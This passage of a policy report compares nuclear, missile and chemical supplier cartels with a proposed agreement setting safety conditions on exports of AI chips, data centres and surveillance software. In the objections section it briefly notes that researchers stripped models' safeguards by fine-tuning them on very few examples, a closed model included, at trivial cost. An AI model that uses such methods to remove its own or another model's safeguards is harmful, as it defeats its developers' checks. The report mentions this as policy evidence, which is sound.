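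A stricter supplier soon lost a sale because of this gap. In 1979 Argentina was choosing a supplier for its third power reactor. Canada insisted on full-scope safeguards and bid several hundred million dollars less than West Germany, which did not insist on them. Argentina bought the reactor from West Germany and a plant to make heavy water, which the reactor needed, from Switzerland. Argentina had other reasons to avoid Canada, including a long quarrel over the cost of an earlier reactor. But the bids, the difference in safeguards and the result are all known, which makes this much better evidence of undercutting than anything published about AI. All three suppliers had accepted the 1978 guidelines, and West Germany and Switzerland met them, so the agreed minimum did not protect Canada when it asked for more.

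By then the group had stopped meeting. France feared developing countries would see another meeting as suppliers uniting against them, and the Carter administration was focused on an international study of reprocessing. The group held no full meeting between 1977 and 1991, although its guidelines stayed in force.

The lack of meetings caused problems for Britain almost immediately. It had known since 1976 that Pakistan might be buying inverters, devices that control the speed of electric motors. Inverters are common in factories, but a few high-frequency types can drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. In 1978 Britain decided to control its own exports. A trade official reluctantly agreed, but worried about the harm to ordinary business and wanted other countries to impose controls too. Britain then had to approach them one by one, starting with five governments whose companies made inverters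 and six whose companies might. It left out other countries that could have made them, including the Soviet Union and China. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978, and controls on goods of this kind remained patchy for more than a decade.

### Why the rule changed in 1992

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme with industrial equipment bought abroad. France also decided to join the NPT, and did so in August 1992. With France in the treaty, every government in the group would be a member, so they could demand full-scope safeguards from buyers without restricting trade with one another. The United States, Germany and several others already required these safeguards under national policy, and gained from having their competitors require them too.

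In April 1992 the group, by now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new exports to countries without nuclear weapons, with exceptions for safety and existing contracts. It also adopted a list of 67 categories of "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

By a British count, six of the seven original suppliers would have accepted full-scope safeguards in 1975 if the seventh, France, had. France joined the group because it was promised that decisions would be made by consensus, but this also let it block the rule for 17 years. The agreement still had some value in the meantime, because it kept inspections on the goods themselves. Members needed a shock and a change in French policy before they could adopt full-scope safeguards.

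### Exceptions for India and Pakistan

Neither India nor Pakistan has joined the NPT or accepted full-scope safeguards, so the 1992 rule should have ended most nuclear sales to both. But Russia, China and the United States each found a way around it.

By 1994 other members were worried about Russian plans to sell India enriched uranium and a power plant. Russia argued that it had agreed to the plant in 1988, before the rule existed. In 2001 it also sent fuel to the Indian reactors at Tarapur, citing the safety exception. Almost all the other members rejected this justification, but they could not stop the shipment. The rule still had some effect, because in 2004 Russia turned down an Indian request for more fuel, citing its obligations to the group. It resumed supplies in 2006, after the United States announced that it also wanted to sell nuclear technology to India.

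When China joined the group in 2004, it had already built one reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and agreed to build another. It later agreed to build two more there, which it described as part of the earlier deal. Several members disputed this. China went on to build two larger reactors near Karachi, reportedly with a loan of about $6.5 billion, and started work on a fifth reactor at Chashma in December 2024. Other members have complained, but none has penalized China.

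The United States asked for an exception openly. It wanted India as a strategic partner, and its companies wanted to sell reactors. In September 2008, after resistance from Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and others, the group allowed members to supply India's civilian nuclear plants. In return, India separated these plants from its military ones and opened them to inspection, promised to continue its pause in nuclear tests, and tightened its export controls. Members have to report the sales they approve. According to the group's official history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), they have done so at every regular meeting since.

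The waiver opened India's market to all suppliers, including France and Russia, but American companies had still not started building a reactor there by 2025. It also weakened the American case against China's reactor sales to Pakistan. American officials could hardly argue that countries outside the NPT should never receive reactors, so they had to argue that Pakistan, whose scientist Khan had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, deserved less trust than India.

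In these cases the suppliers acted in public and justified their actions under the rules, which had little in common with secret cheating on an export loan. They also kept some safeguards, since all the power reactors they sold are under inspection. But in effect they went back to the weaker standard of 1978, which allowed a country to have uninspected weapons plants alongside inspected reactors. Members had a rule, regular meetings and good information, but nothing that would make a major power give up a sale to a favoured partner.

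### When rivals restrain themselves

Rival great powers have sometimes helped nuclear technology spread and sometimes worked together to contain it. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Colgan and Miller, 2019) explains why the United States and the Soviet Union did both in the 1950s. Each led a group of weaker states and wanted to keep them loyal. President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology made the Soviet Union look selfish unless it did the same, a pressure Colgan and Miller call "competitive shaming". The two then tried to outbid each other with offers of reactors and training. But neither wanted its followers to acquire bombs and stop needing protection, so they cooperated to create the IAEA to put safeguards on the help they gave.

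Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that when suppliers compete, a buyer can threaten to go elsewhere and so obtain technology that each of them would prefer to withhold. The great powers can prevent this by organising a cartel, which is easier when there are few of them and their rivalry is mild. According to Early's summary in *Article Review 136* (2020), Gheorghe finds that countries that wanted a bomb got foreign help more easily early in the Cold War than during the détente of the 1970s or after the Soviet collapse. Gheorghe expects the present period, with several competing powers, to be the most dangerous.

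The dates fit well, since the London group formed during détente and full-scope safeguards became the rule when the United States had no equal. But France, which was not a superpower, delayed that rule for most of two decades, and the United States pushed through the exception for India at the height of its power. A dominant power may be able to organise a cartel, but it can also exempt its friends from the rules. Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, counts more than thirty states that have sought the bomb and only ten that obtained it. Restraint among suppliers therefore seems to have had some effect, although many of the others also gave up for reasons of their own.

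### Enrichment and the Gulf reactor deals

Saudi Arabia has recently tested whether competing suppliers can keep requiring reactor buyers to promise never to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. The United Arab Emirates made this promise in a 2009 agreement with the United States, and later that year ordered four reactors from a South Korean group for about $20 billion. The Korean design contained American technology, so South Korea could not easily have helped the Emirates avoid the American terms.

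Saudi Arabia refused to make the same promise, saying that it wanted to use its own uranium and, at times, that it would seek a bomb if Iran got one. It could also turn to other suppliers. In 2018 Rick Perry, the American energy secretary, warned Congress that Russia and China cared little about non-proliferation and would sell reactors if the United States did not. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2023 that Saudi Arabia was considering a Chinese bid, and that Saudi officials admitted they were doing so partly to get the United States to relax its terms.

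In November 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia announced that they had finished negotiating a nuclear agreement. Early in 2026, arms-control specialists warned that a summary sent to Congress appeared to leave room for enrichment in Saudi Arabia. If so, the United States was ready to relax a condition while Saudi Arabia was using a Chinese offer as leverage. But the terms of China's offer are not public, and the United States also wanted Saudi cooperation on defence, investment and relations with Israel.

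The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines do not require reactor buyers to give up enrichment, so they did not settle the matter. In the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), the group set stricter criteria for selling enrichment technology itself. A supplier can meet these criteria and still sell reactors to a country that plans to develop enrichment on its own. The promise to give up enrichment was an American condition that went beyond the common minimum, as Canada's condition did in 1979.

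A concession to Saudi Arabia could also spread to the Emirates, whose agreement lets them ask for new terms if the United States gives a neighbour a better deal. Such a clause reassures a buyer that accepts strict conditions early, but it also makes every later exception harder to grant, because the earlier buyer may ask for the same terms.

### Missiles and armed drones

Seven Western governments created the Missile Technology Control Regime in April 1987 to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members, including Russia but not China. Its rules are not legally binding. The strictest applies to "Category I" systems, which can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members apply a "strong presumption" against exporting these and should approve sales only rarely. They consider smaller systems, in Category II, case by case.

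An unpiloted aircraft can deliver a warhead too, so the regime treated large drones as missiles. The American Reaper, which can carry about 1,700 kilograms, was in Category I. When armed drones became useful in ordinary wars, the United States sold them to a few close allies, starting with Britain, and refused most other buyers.

China applied to join the regime in 2004, but the members did not admit it. It later began selling armed drones, including to Jordan and the Emirates, which had failed to get them from the United States. The Chinese drones were an adequate substitute. Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann found that 18 countries acquired armed drones between 2011 and 2019, and that 11 of these got them from China. Most of the Chinese models carried less than 500 kilograms, so the presumption against Category I exports would not have applied to them even if China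 had been a member.

The United States asked the other MTCR members to exempt slower drones from the strict rule, but could not get a consensus. In July 2020 it announced that it would act alone and treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour, including the Reaper, as Category II. The White House said the existing standards "give an unfair advantage to countries outside of the MTCR" and hurt American industry. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review large drones like military aircraft rather than missiles. Reuters had reported that the change would make it easier to sell more than a hundred Reapers to Saudi Arabia, which already owned Chinese drones.

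This is the clearest case of a member relaxing a rule because an outsider was selling. A competing supplier existed outside the agreement, buyers had gone to it, and the White House publicly gave this as a reason for the change. None of the AI cases has all three features. Participants in the export credit agreement loosened its limits together in 2023, whereas the United States changed its own reading of the missile rule after other members had declined to change the text.

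Competition was only one cause of the change. The members had written the rule for missiles, and a slow drone that returns to base is a poor way to deliver a nuclear weapon, so they had some reason to revise it anyway. Turkey, a member, was also winning many customers with a cheap drone that was too light for Category I. The American manufacturer had lobbied for the change for years.

The United States relaxed its rule on whether it would sell drones, but it still insisted on limits on their use. In November 2020 it proposed to sell the Emirates 18 Reaper drones along with F-35 fighter aircraft. A year later the Emirates suspended the talks, partly because of American restrictions on how they could operate the aircraft, and the United States did not complete the sale.

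### How no-undercut rules work

If one government refuses an export licence, the buyer may turn to a company in another country. Several supplier groups try to prevent this with a no-undercut rule. The Australia Group, which covers materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons, publishes a clear version in its *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015).

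Suppose that a laboratory wants a large fermenter, a tank for growing microbes that can make vaccines or biological weapons. It asks a Danish company, but the Danish government suspects a weapons programme and refuses the licence. The rule then works in four steps:

1. **Notice.** Denmark tells the other members what it has refused and to whom.
2. **Comparison.** The laboratory orders a similar fermenter from an Italian company. Italian officials check the application against earlier refusals. The rule applies if the equipment has the same or similar specifications and would go to the same recipient.
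3. **Consultation.** Italy must talk to Denmark before it grants a licence. Denmark can explain its suspicions, which may rest on intelligence that Italy does not have.
4. **Decision.** Italy decides for itself. Denmark cannot veto the sale.

The main groups differ in how much they ask of the second government.

| Group | What a member must do before selling what another has refused | How long a refusal counts |
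|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, dual-use goods | Consult the government that refused | As long as the notice is active |
| Australia Group | Consult the government that refused | Until the refusal expires or the government withdraws it |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Nothing, but it must tell all members afterwards | Three years |

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and a wide range of dual-use goods. Its members include Russia but not China. Its *Initial Elements* (1996) leave every decision to the exporting government. If a member licenses a sale that another has refused in the past three years, it must notify all the others within 60 days, and preferably within 30. The goods may have arrived by then. For the less sensitive goods on its list, members report refusals only twice a year and in aggregate, and the suggested contents of these reports do not include the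 buyer's name. A government might therefore undercut another without knowing it.

European Union members have a stricter rule for arms exports. Before approving a sale, a government must consult any other member that has refused an essentially identical one in the past three years. It can still approve the sale, but it must explain its reasons in detail.

Governments wanted to keep the freedom to decide their own exports. Under CoCom, the Western group that restricted exports to communist countries during the Cold War, each member could veto the others' sales. France told its partners in 1975 that it did not want a similar system for nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group still stresses that it neither approves nor denies exports.

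The rules also depend on members reporting their refusals promptly and completely. Soon after members of the nuclear group began to exchange notices of refusals, they complained of delays and decided to build a computer system for sharing them. GAO found in 2002 that the United States had failed to report more than two dozen refusals to the Australia Group. Some refusals never produce a notice, for example when an official quietly advises a company not to apply. Governments can also use "catch-all" powers to stop exports of goods that are not on the Australia Group's lists if they suspect a weapons use, but the group's notices leave out these refusals. Other governments may most need a warning in these cases, because their own officials have no list to check.

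The notices are confidential, so nobody outside the groups can tell how often consultation has changed a decision. According to the official history of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, almost all its members' refusals concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Members therefore use the rule mainly against a few buyers that most of them already distrust.

### Spreading refusals or spreading concessions

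A no-undercut rule and the matching rule for export credits both rely on governments telling each other about particular deals, but the first tightens terms and the second loosens them. Under a no-undercut rule, consultation after one government refuses a sale encourages the others to refuse too. If this works perfectly, the buyer can't get the goods. Matching lets other governments offer a looser loan once one of them has, so if it works perfectly, the buyer gets the looser terms from any supplier it chooses.

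Matching is easier to enforce because a government that matches a rival protects its own exporter, while a no-undercut rule requires a government to give up a sale it could have made. In the earlier two-supplier example, dropping a condition was worth $250 to a supplier. If Supplier A refuses to sell at all and nobody else is bidding, Supplier B can win the whole $1,000 contract. B will consult A honestly and then refuse only if avoiding the dangers of the sale, or A's reaction to it, is worth at least $1,000 to B.

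A notice of refusal can help a less careful supplier by identifying a buyer who still needs the goods. This risk is greatest under the Wassenaar rule, which does not require members to consult before making a sale that another member has refused. The groups reduce the risk by admitting only governments with working export controls and some shared view of the dangers, but this leaves less careful suppliers outside the agreements.

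Suppliers outside an agreement cause a different problem for each rule. Participants in the export credit agreement can keep the sale by matching an outsider's loan. Members of a no-undercut group can only keep refusing and lose the order to the outsider. They may accept that loss when the order is for a plutonium plant, which few others can build. When the United States refused to sell armed drones, buyers found a good enough substitute in China, and the United States eventually changed its policy to compete for those sales.

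## What would an AI supplier agreement have to contain?

An AI supplier agreement would need to set a minimum for each safety condition, in terms that rival suppliers could check. It would also need a response to undercutting other than matching the looser terms. In 2026 suppliers could come close to this for advanced chips and for data centres they run themselves, but not for open-weight models or for software that buyers run on their own servers.

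### Proposals so far

The nearest thing to a supplier agreement for surveillance technology is a voluntary code of conduct on export controls and human rights, which governments endorsed in March 2023 at the second Summit for Democracy. Thompson Hine (2023) lists 24 subscribing states, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The list does not include China, India, the United Arab Emirates or Israel, the main source of the spyware sales described earlier.

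States that subscribe to the *Code of Conduct for Enhancing Export Controls of Goods and Technology*, available from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), promise to control exports to users who could commit serious human-rights abuses with them, to share information about risks, and to "seek assurances" that recipients will not misuse or resell the goods. They also agreed to discuss concerns about licence applications at regular meetings. But a government could seek an assurance, fail to get it and sell anyway. The code also does not list uses that every state must forbid, or require a state to consult anyone before selling what another has refused to sell.

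The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) points out that the code names no products except "surveillance technologies", and that the states left its scope to later meetings. But the United States amended its own export regulations at the same time to refer explicitly to protecting human rights, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct* (2023).

Researchers have gone further on chips. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would limit the chips they export to any state that inspectors had not found compliant with AI safeguards. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between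 6 and 59. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends chip tracking and common security standards as preparation for a much wider treaty. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, suggests a "safety-conditioned export framework", in which manufacturers would build tamper-resistant modules into their chips and get access to more markets in return. All of these are research proposals, and governments are not negotiating any of them.

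Early in 2026, Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that the American government was considering a draft rule for countries that wanted 200,000 chips or more. These countries might have to give security guarantees or invest in American data centres. A supplier agreement would have to rule out investment as an alternative to security guarantees, because investment does nothing to keep chips from smugglers.

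None of these proposals sets minimum terms for a whole package, so the minimum terms, responses and example deal below are this report's own reasoning, except where a source is named.

### A minimum for each condition

The table splits safe operation into testing and incident reporting, because a rival would have to check them in different ways.

| Condition | Possible minimum | What a rival could see | What could escape |
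|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location and resale | Chips stay at the named site, and the operator does not rent them to barred customers | Results of location checks and surprise inspections | Rental through a front company |
| Data-centre security | A named level of a published standard, with a yearly outside audit | The auditor's certificate | Insiders, and weaknesses the auditor misses |
| Banned uses | No face search without a judge's order | The contract, the software's settings and a sample of the search log | False order numbers, or searches on another system |
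| Testing | Agreed tests before launch and after major updates | A summary of the results | Dangers the tests do not cover |
| Incident reporting | A report on any serious failure within 72 hours | The duty in the contract and the number of reports | Failures that nobody reports |

**Chip location** is the easiest to verify, using the timed messages described earlier. The chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds. If a server in Nairobi gets the reply within 4 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, because light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the exchange goes both ways. A chip in Beijing, more than 9,000 kilometres away, would need at least 60 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, though, because a busy network also causes delays.

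CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) therefore recommends combining these checks with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET considers the cost feasible but not trivial, and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

Technology for tracking chips is already in limited use. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated timed location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. In March 2026 the American chip industry's association called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a congressman's account that Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him it could comply. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require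 non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its tool for verifying the identity and location of their chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips.

A rival government would also have to trust whoever runs the checks. CSET proposes an independent operator certified by the American Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The US government might accept that, but the Chinese government probably wouldn't. Gomes suggests regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN, which would also give buyers a say in the checks. These authorities would first need money and technical staff.

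Inspectors should arrive with little or no warning. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for allowing "periodic" audits, because an owner who knows the date can hide the evidence. The bill also treats audits and location checks as alternatives, but an agreement could require both. Suppliers need to secure access for inspectors before delivery. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that American conditions on H200 chips sold to China are difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are there. Inspections also take staff, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the American agency's resources as extremely constrained.

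Location checks miss customers who rent the chips over the internet, a gap that BIS (2026) aimed to close with its November rule. So the operator would also have to keep records of its large customers and show those records to an auditor.

**Data-centre security** already has published standards. The American call for proposals cites one from the standards agency NIST, Special Publication 800-53B, which groups security measures into low, moderate and high levels. An agreement could require the high level wherever the weights of an advanced closed model are stored, and the moderate level for a tax helpline. Participants would also need a fixed list of equivalent standards, because otherwise each could choose an easy one.

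Governments can also approve an operator in advance instead of reviewing every shipment. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes a voluntary American programme that does this for data centres under strict compliance measures. A rival would see only the certificate, because its spies could use a full audit report to find out where to break in. Hardware that proves which software it is running could one day reduce the need for trust. According to Gomes, though, most such protection still runs on ordinary processors. In tests Gomes cites, graphics chips were on average twelve times as fast as those processors.

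**Banned uses** need narrow wording. Two governments can check whether a camera system blocks face searches until an officer enters a court order number, but they could argue for years about whether it "respects human rights". An auditor could test the block before delivery and later compare the search log with the court's records. This check works only if the police share their logs and judges read the orders they sign. Chip-level controls would not help much here. Gomes's proposed rules would record large training runs and tie the most capable models to approved machines, but would not restrict what a model is used for.

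**Testing** may be the easiest condition to sell, because buyers have their own reasons to want it. A finance ministry, for example, would want to know how often a model gives wrong tax advice. The Institute for Progress proposes that the United States include "sovereign evaluation capabilities" in its packages, so that buyers can judge how well a model performs and whether it complies with local rules. An agreement could require every supplier to give buyers the access needed to run these tests.

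**Incident reporting** is harder to check, because an operator that reports nothing for two years may be careful or may be hiding incidents. A rival can confirm that the contract requires reports and names someone to receive them. To encourage honesty, participants could agree to punish only concealment and never to treat a prompt report as a breach in itself.

### Why matching would backfire

An agreement should keep notification but replace matching, because matching a dropped safety condition, unlike matching a cheap loan, mainly harms the buyer's citizens. In the two-supplier example, when only Supplier B drops the requirement for a judge's order, citizens still have a 25 per cent chance of keeping that safeguard, because Supplier A may win the deal. If Supplier A drops it too, that chance falls to zero. Over many sales, matching would also give buyers two suppliers offering looser terms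 instead of one.

One replacement is a no-undercut rule, which restricts other suppliers after one refuses a sale. Nuclear and chemical suppliers already use a weak form of it. For AI, the rule could apply to the safety condition instead of the whole sale. Once A's government reports that a buyer has rejected the requirement for a judge's order, B may still sell the police system, but only with the same requirement. B then gives up only the $250 advantage from dropping the requirement, not the whole $1,000 contract. This works as long as the buyer still wants to buy from one of them, which is more likely for advanced chips than for camera software.

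Participants could also withdraw public finance or export licences from an exporter that drops a condition. In the example, B gains $150 by dropping the rule, so losing support worth more than that would deter B if the others always found out. If they found out only half the time, the loss would have to exceed $300.

Loans alone may not be worth enough to keep exporters to the agreement. IAPS calculated that even if EXIM and its sister agency, the International Development Finance Corporation, lent only to AI projects, they would not greatly increase the money available to American companies. It considers faster export licensing one of the most valuable things the government can offer. Under the call for proposals, officials provide support when they judge it to be in the American interest, so they could refuse it to a consortium that drops a safety condition. But a government would have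 to punish its own exporter just as that exporter was about to win a deal, and Britain's retreat on its bribery rules shows how strongly exporters can resist.

The remaining option is to keep the rule and compensate the buyer with a better price or loan. After B has dropped the rule, A expects to lose $750 if it does nothing and $600 if it drops the rule as well. A discount that restored even odds would leave A with an expected loss of $500 plus the expected cost of the discount. A would therefore prefer the discount to doing nothing if its expected cost is below $250, and to dropping the rule if its expected cost is below $100.

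Export credit could pay for some of this. Participants could not go below the Arrangement's minimum interest rates, but they could agree to allow extra years to repay loans for a data centre with all the safety conditions, as they do for climate projects. This would help more with the building and its power supply than with the chips, which have shorter useful lives. A grant towards audits and court-order software would be simpler.

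Besides requiring a discount, compensation would teach buyers that a lax rival offer gets them a better price, and some would invent one. A's government would have to verify the offer first, as it must before matching a loan. But compensation is the only one of these responses that A can use against an outsider without dropping the rule or risking the sale. Refusal and the loss of support work only if B's government has joined.

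### One deal from notice to inspection

Suppose the governments of A and B have joined an agreement that has these rules and uses the Arrangement's deadlines. The buyer is the government from the opening example, and it wants the same package.

1. **Notice.** On 1 June 2027 B's government tells the other participants what its exporter plans to offer. The notice names the buyer and the site and lists the safety conditions, but leaves out the price. Most of the conditions meet the minimums. On face searches, the notice promises only that the police will follow national law. B's government must wait ten days before it commits itself.
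2. **Objection.** On 3 June A's government points out that national law lets officers search without a judge. B's government has two working days, until 7 June, to clarify. It replies that the buyer struck the judge's order out of the draft contract.
3. **Meeting.** A's government asks for a meeting, which the secretariat must arrange within five working days, by 14 June. B's offer cannot take effect before the participants know the outcome.
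4. **Response.** B's government can put the judge's order back or show that a local procedure protects people equally well. If it does neither, it must withhold credit and licences from the whole package. Withholding them only from the police system would let B sell the rest with public support and add the cameras later. A may improve its price but may not drop the rule. B's government puts the order back, and the buyer chooses B because it is cheaper.
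5. **Record.** B's government files the final conditions with the secretariat. Participants in the Arrangement already do something similar, because they report on loans again after committing to them, according to the OECD.
6. **Check after delivery.** Three months after the data centre opens, an independent operator sends a message to all ten thousand chips, and 9,900 reply fast enough. Inspectors arrive the next day. They find 80 of the others switched off in a storeroom and cannot find the last 20. Auditors also compare 60 randomly chosen face searches with court records, and three have no matching order. If 5 per cent of all searches lacked an order, a sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.
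7. **Consequence.** B stops sending replacement chips until the buyer accounts for the missing 20, and suspends face searches until the police explain the three cases. The secretariat tells A's government what the inspectors found and what B did about it.

The procedure delays the sale by about two weeks, which a government buying a national data centre can probably accept. The last step is the least reliable, because by then B has been paid and does not want to upset its customer. If B did nothing, A's government could demand another meeting, and B's exporter could lose support for its next deal. That threat is weak against a company that does not expect another deal soon. B can suspend the searches only if it still runs the system.

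### Five objections

**Suppliers can't enforce conditions on open-weight models.** Gomes cites experiments in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples. The method also worked on a closed model, through the developer's training service, for less than 20 cents. But a developer that hosts its model can watch for such attempts and close the account, while the publisher of an open-weight model may never learn of them. Banning exports of open-weight models wouldn't help much either, since anyone can copy those already online. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative would push users towards places that nobody monitors.

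An agreement's rules on location, security and customers could still cover the data-centre chips that the largest open-weight models need. Gomes also proposes chips that report to a licensing authority at regular intervals and lose some of their capability if they fail to. A site without an internet connection could renew its licence by physical delivery. But chips already in use would stay outside the scheme for years, and smaller models run on ordinary computers that no supplier agreement would cover.

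**Private deals need no public credit.** A company that pays for its own data centre abroad has no official loan to lose. For advanced American chips, the US government can attach safety conditions to export licences instead, but only where it requires a licence. Participants would have to close licence exemptions, such as the one for American companies building in Brazil or Indonesia, or apply the same conditions to them. Ordinary camera software often needs neither a loan nor a licence.

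**AI services change after the contract is signed.** Suppliers update models, and buyers may use spare computing power for something new. The Arrangement lets governments loosen a loan's terms after the contract takes effect only to avoid or reduce losses, for example when a borrower is about to default. An AI agreement could also cover later changes, by requiring a new notice whenever a supplier removes a condition, replaces the model or adds a sensitive application. Routine security updates would have to be exempt, since a ten-day wait would leave the system open to attack.

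**Terms are commercially secret.** A rival needs to know the safety conditions but not the price or the chip design, so the notices could leave out most of what a company wants to protect. The independent operator could report the number of missing chips without publishing a floor plan. The contract would have to allow this disclosure from the start, because a broad confidentiality clause could otherwise forbid it. Some buyers will still object. For example, a police force may not want foreign governments to know which cameras it has bought.

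**Competition law may restrict what companies can agree.** Companies that agree among themselves to offer the same terms, or to refuse the same customer, risk being treated as a cartel. The risk is lower if governments set the minimum safety conditions and impose them through licences and loans. Officials should also not share a rival's notice with their own exporters, and companies should not use the meetings to discuss prices or divide up markets. National competition laws differ, so participants would still need legal advice before starting, especially on refusals that no law or licence condition requires.

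These objections apply least to advanced chips, which have few makers, often need a licence and can report their location. Data centres run by the supplier come next. A supplier can enforce conditions on models and applications for as long as it hosts them, but mostly cannot do so for open-weight models or software on the buyer's own servers. Suppliers could therefore track ten thousand chips under an agreement and still be unable to stop a police force from using facial recognition on its own computers to find a protester.

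### Where to put the agreement

A special section of the Arrangement would be the quickest to set up. Governments can join one section without joining the rest, as Brazil did with aircraft. The coal ban shows that participants can refuse support for a type of project as well as limit its loans. Participants must also answer an outside government's questions about a competing offer as they would answer each other's, provided that the outsider does the same for them, so these exchanges could begin before it joins any part of the Arrangement.

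But the Arrangement covers only government-backed credit for civilian goods, so it would not cover a cash sale of chips, a private cloud contract or a system for choosing bombing targets. Its negotiators are experts in loans, not in server security or police powers.

Export-control officials know more about diversion and misuse. The Wassenaar Arrangement brings many of them together, but it decides by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block decisions. The 2023 code of conduct is open to any state, and its subscribers could turn their promise to seek assurances into a short list of banned uses. For chips, a small group of exporting governments like the one Belfield proposes would have fewer members to persuade.

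Governments could cover chips in the small group, loans for data centres under the Arrangement and surveillance software under the code. They would then need a single notice for each package. Otherwise a supplier could report the chips to one group and the loan to another, and sell the surveillance software without telling anyone.

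## Would China, newer suppliers and buyers accept such an agreement?

None of the main AI agreements that governments reached in late 2026 sets safety conditions for exports. China would probably reject American-run inspections and limits on surveillance, though it might accept narrow terms against misuse by terrorists and criminals. Many buyers would object too, unless they helped write the terms and got something in return.

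### What governments agreed in late 2026

| Agreement | Who accepted it | What it covers | Nearest thing to an export condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel, September | United States and China | Communication about AI-related incidents | None |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies | Testing, accountability and incident reporting for advanced models | Developers promise to disclose known risks |
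| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November | United States and nine partners | Protection of AI supply chains | Stronger enforcement of each country's own rules |
| Understanding on military AI, November | United States and China | Human involvement in military decisions | None |

The San Francisco Declaration comes closest to a supplier agreement. It is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative begun in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the State Department's list of nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Some early coverage, such as EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), reported eight.

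The declaration's signatories agreed on a framework for identifying technologies whose theft or illicit transfer could help hostile actors. According to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report, the signatories have no common control list and no binding limits on exports to China. The declaration is meant to protect the suppliers' technology from their adversaries. A signatory could still sell police software without limiting its use.

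A related American project might help limit the diversion of chips. In August the State Department invited bids to build a system for verifying cargo in Panama, with up to $50 million available, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The system could show that a crate of chips had passed through the right port, but not where the chips went after delivery.

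The United States and China agreed on their incident channel at a summit in Washington. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Such a notice would come after an incident, but participants in a supplier agreement need notice before a sale.

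The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said both want humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Bessent described a limit on the two countries' own use of AI and did not mention the weapons they sell to others.

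The Paris Declaration is the most useful of the four for conditions on safe operation. According to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will develop a common framework for testing advanced models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and share information about serious incidents. Bahrain and Sierra Leone, both likely buyers of AI, signed it, as did Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The American and Chinese governments did not. It contains no terms of sale, but exporters could write its common tests into their contracts once they exist.

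### Why China might refuse

The day after the San Francisco signing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argued that AI governance "cannot be defined and limited by a few countries".

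China has made this objection for years. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed exclusive groups and called for developing countries to have more say. In 2021 it sponsored a United Nations resolution that criticised "undue restrictions" on exporting technology to developing countries for peaceful purposes. The General Assembly adopted it by 78 votes to 53, so many potential buyers shared the complaint.

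Giving China a role in the negotiations might not be enough to persuade it to join. The export credit talks were meant to give it such a role, and it kept interest rates and transparency out of them. An AI agreement would require more disclosure than those talks sought, because China would have to give notice of planned sales and accept that inspectors might find faults in its exporters' work.

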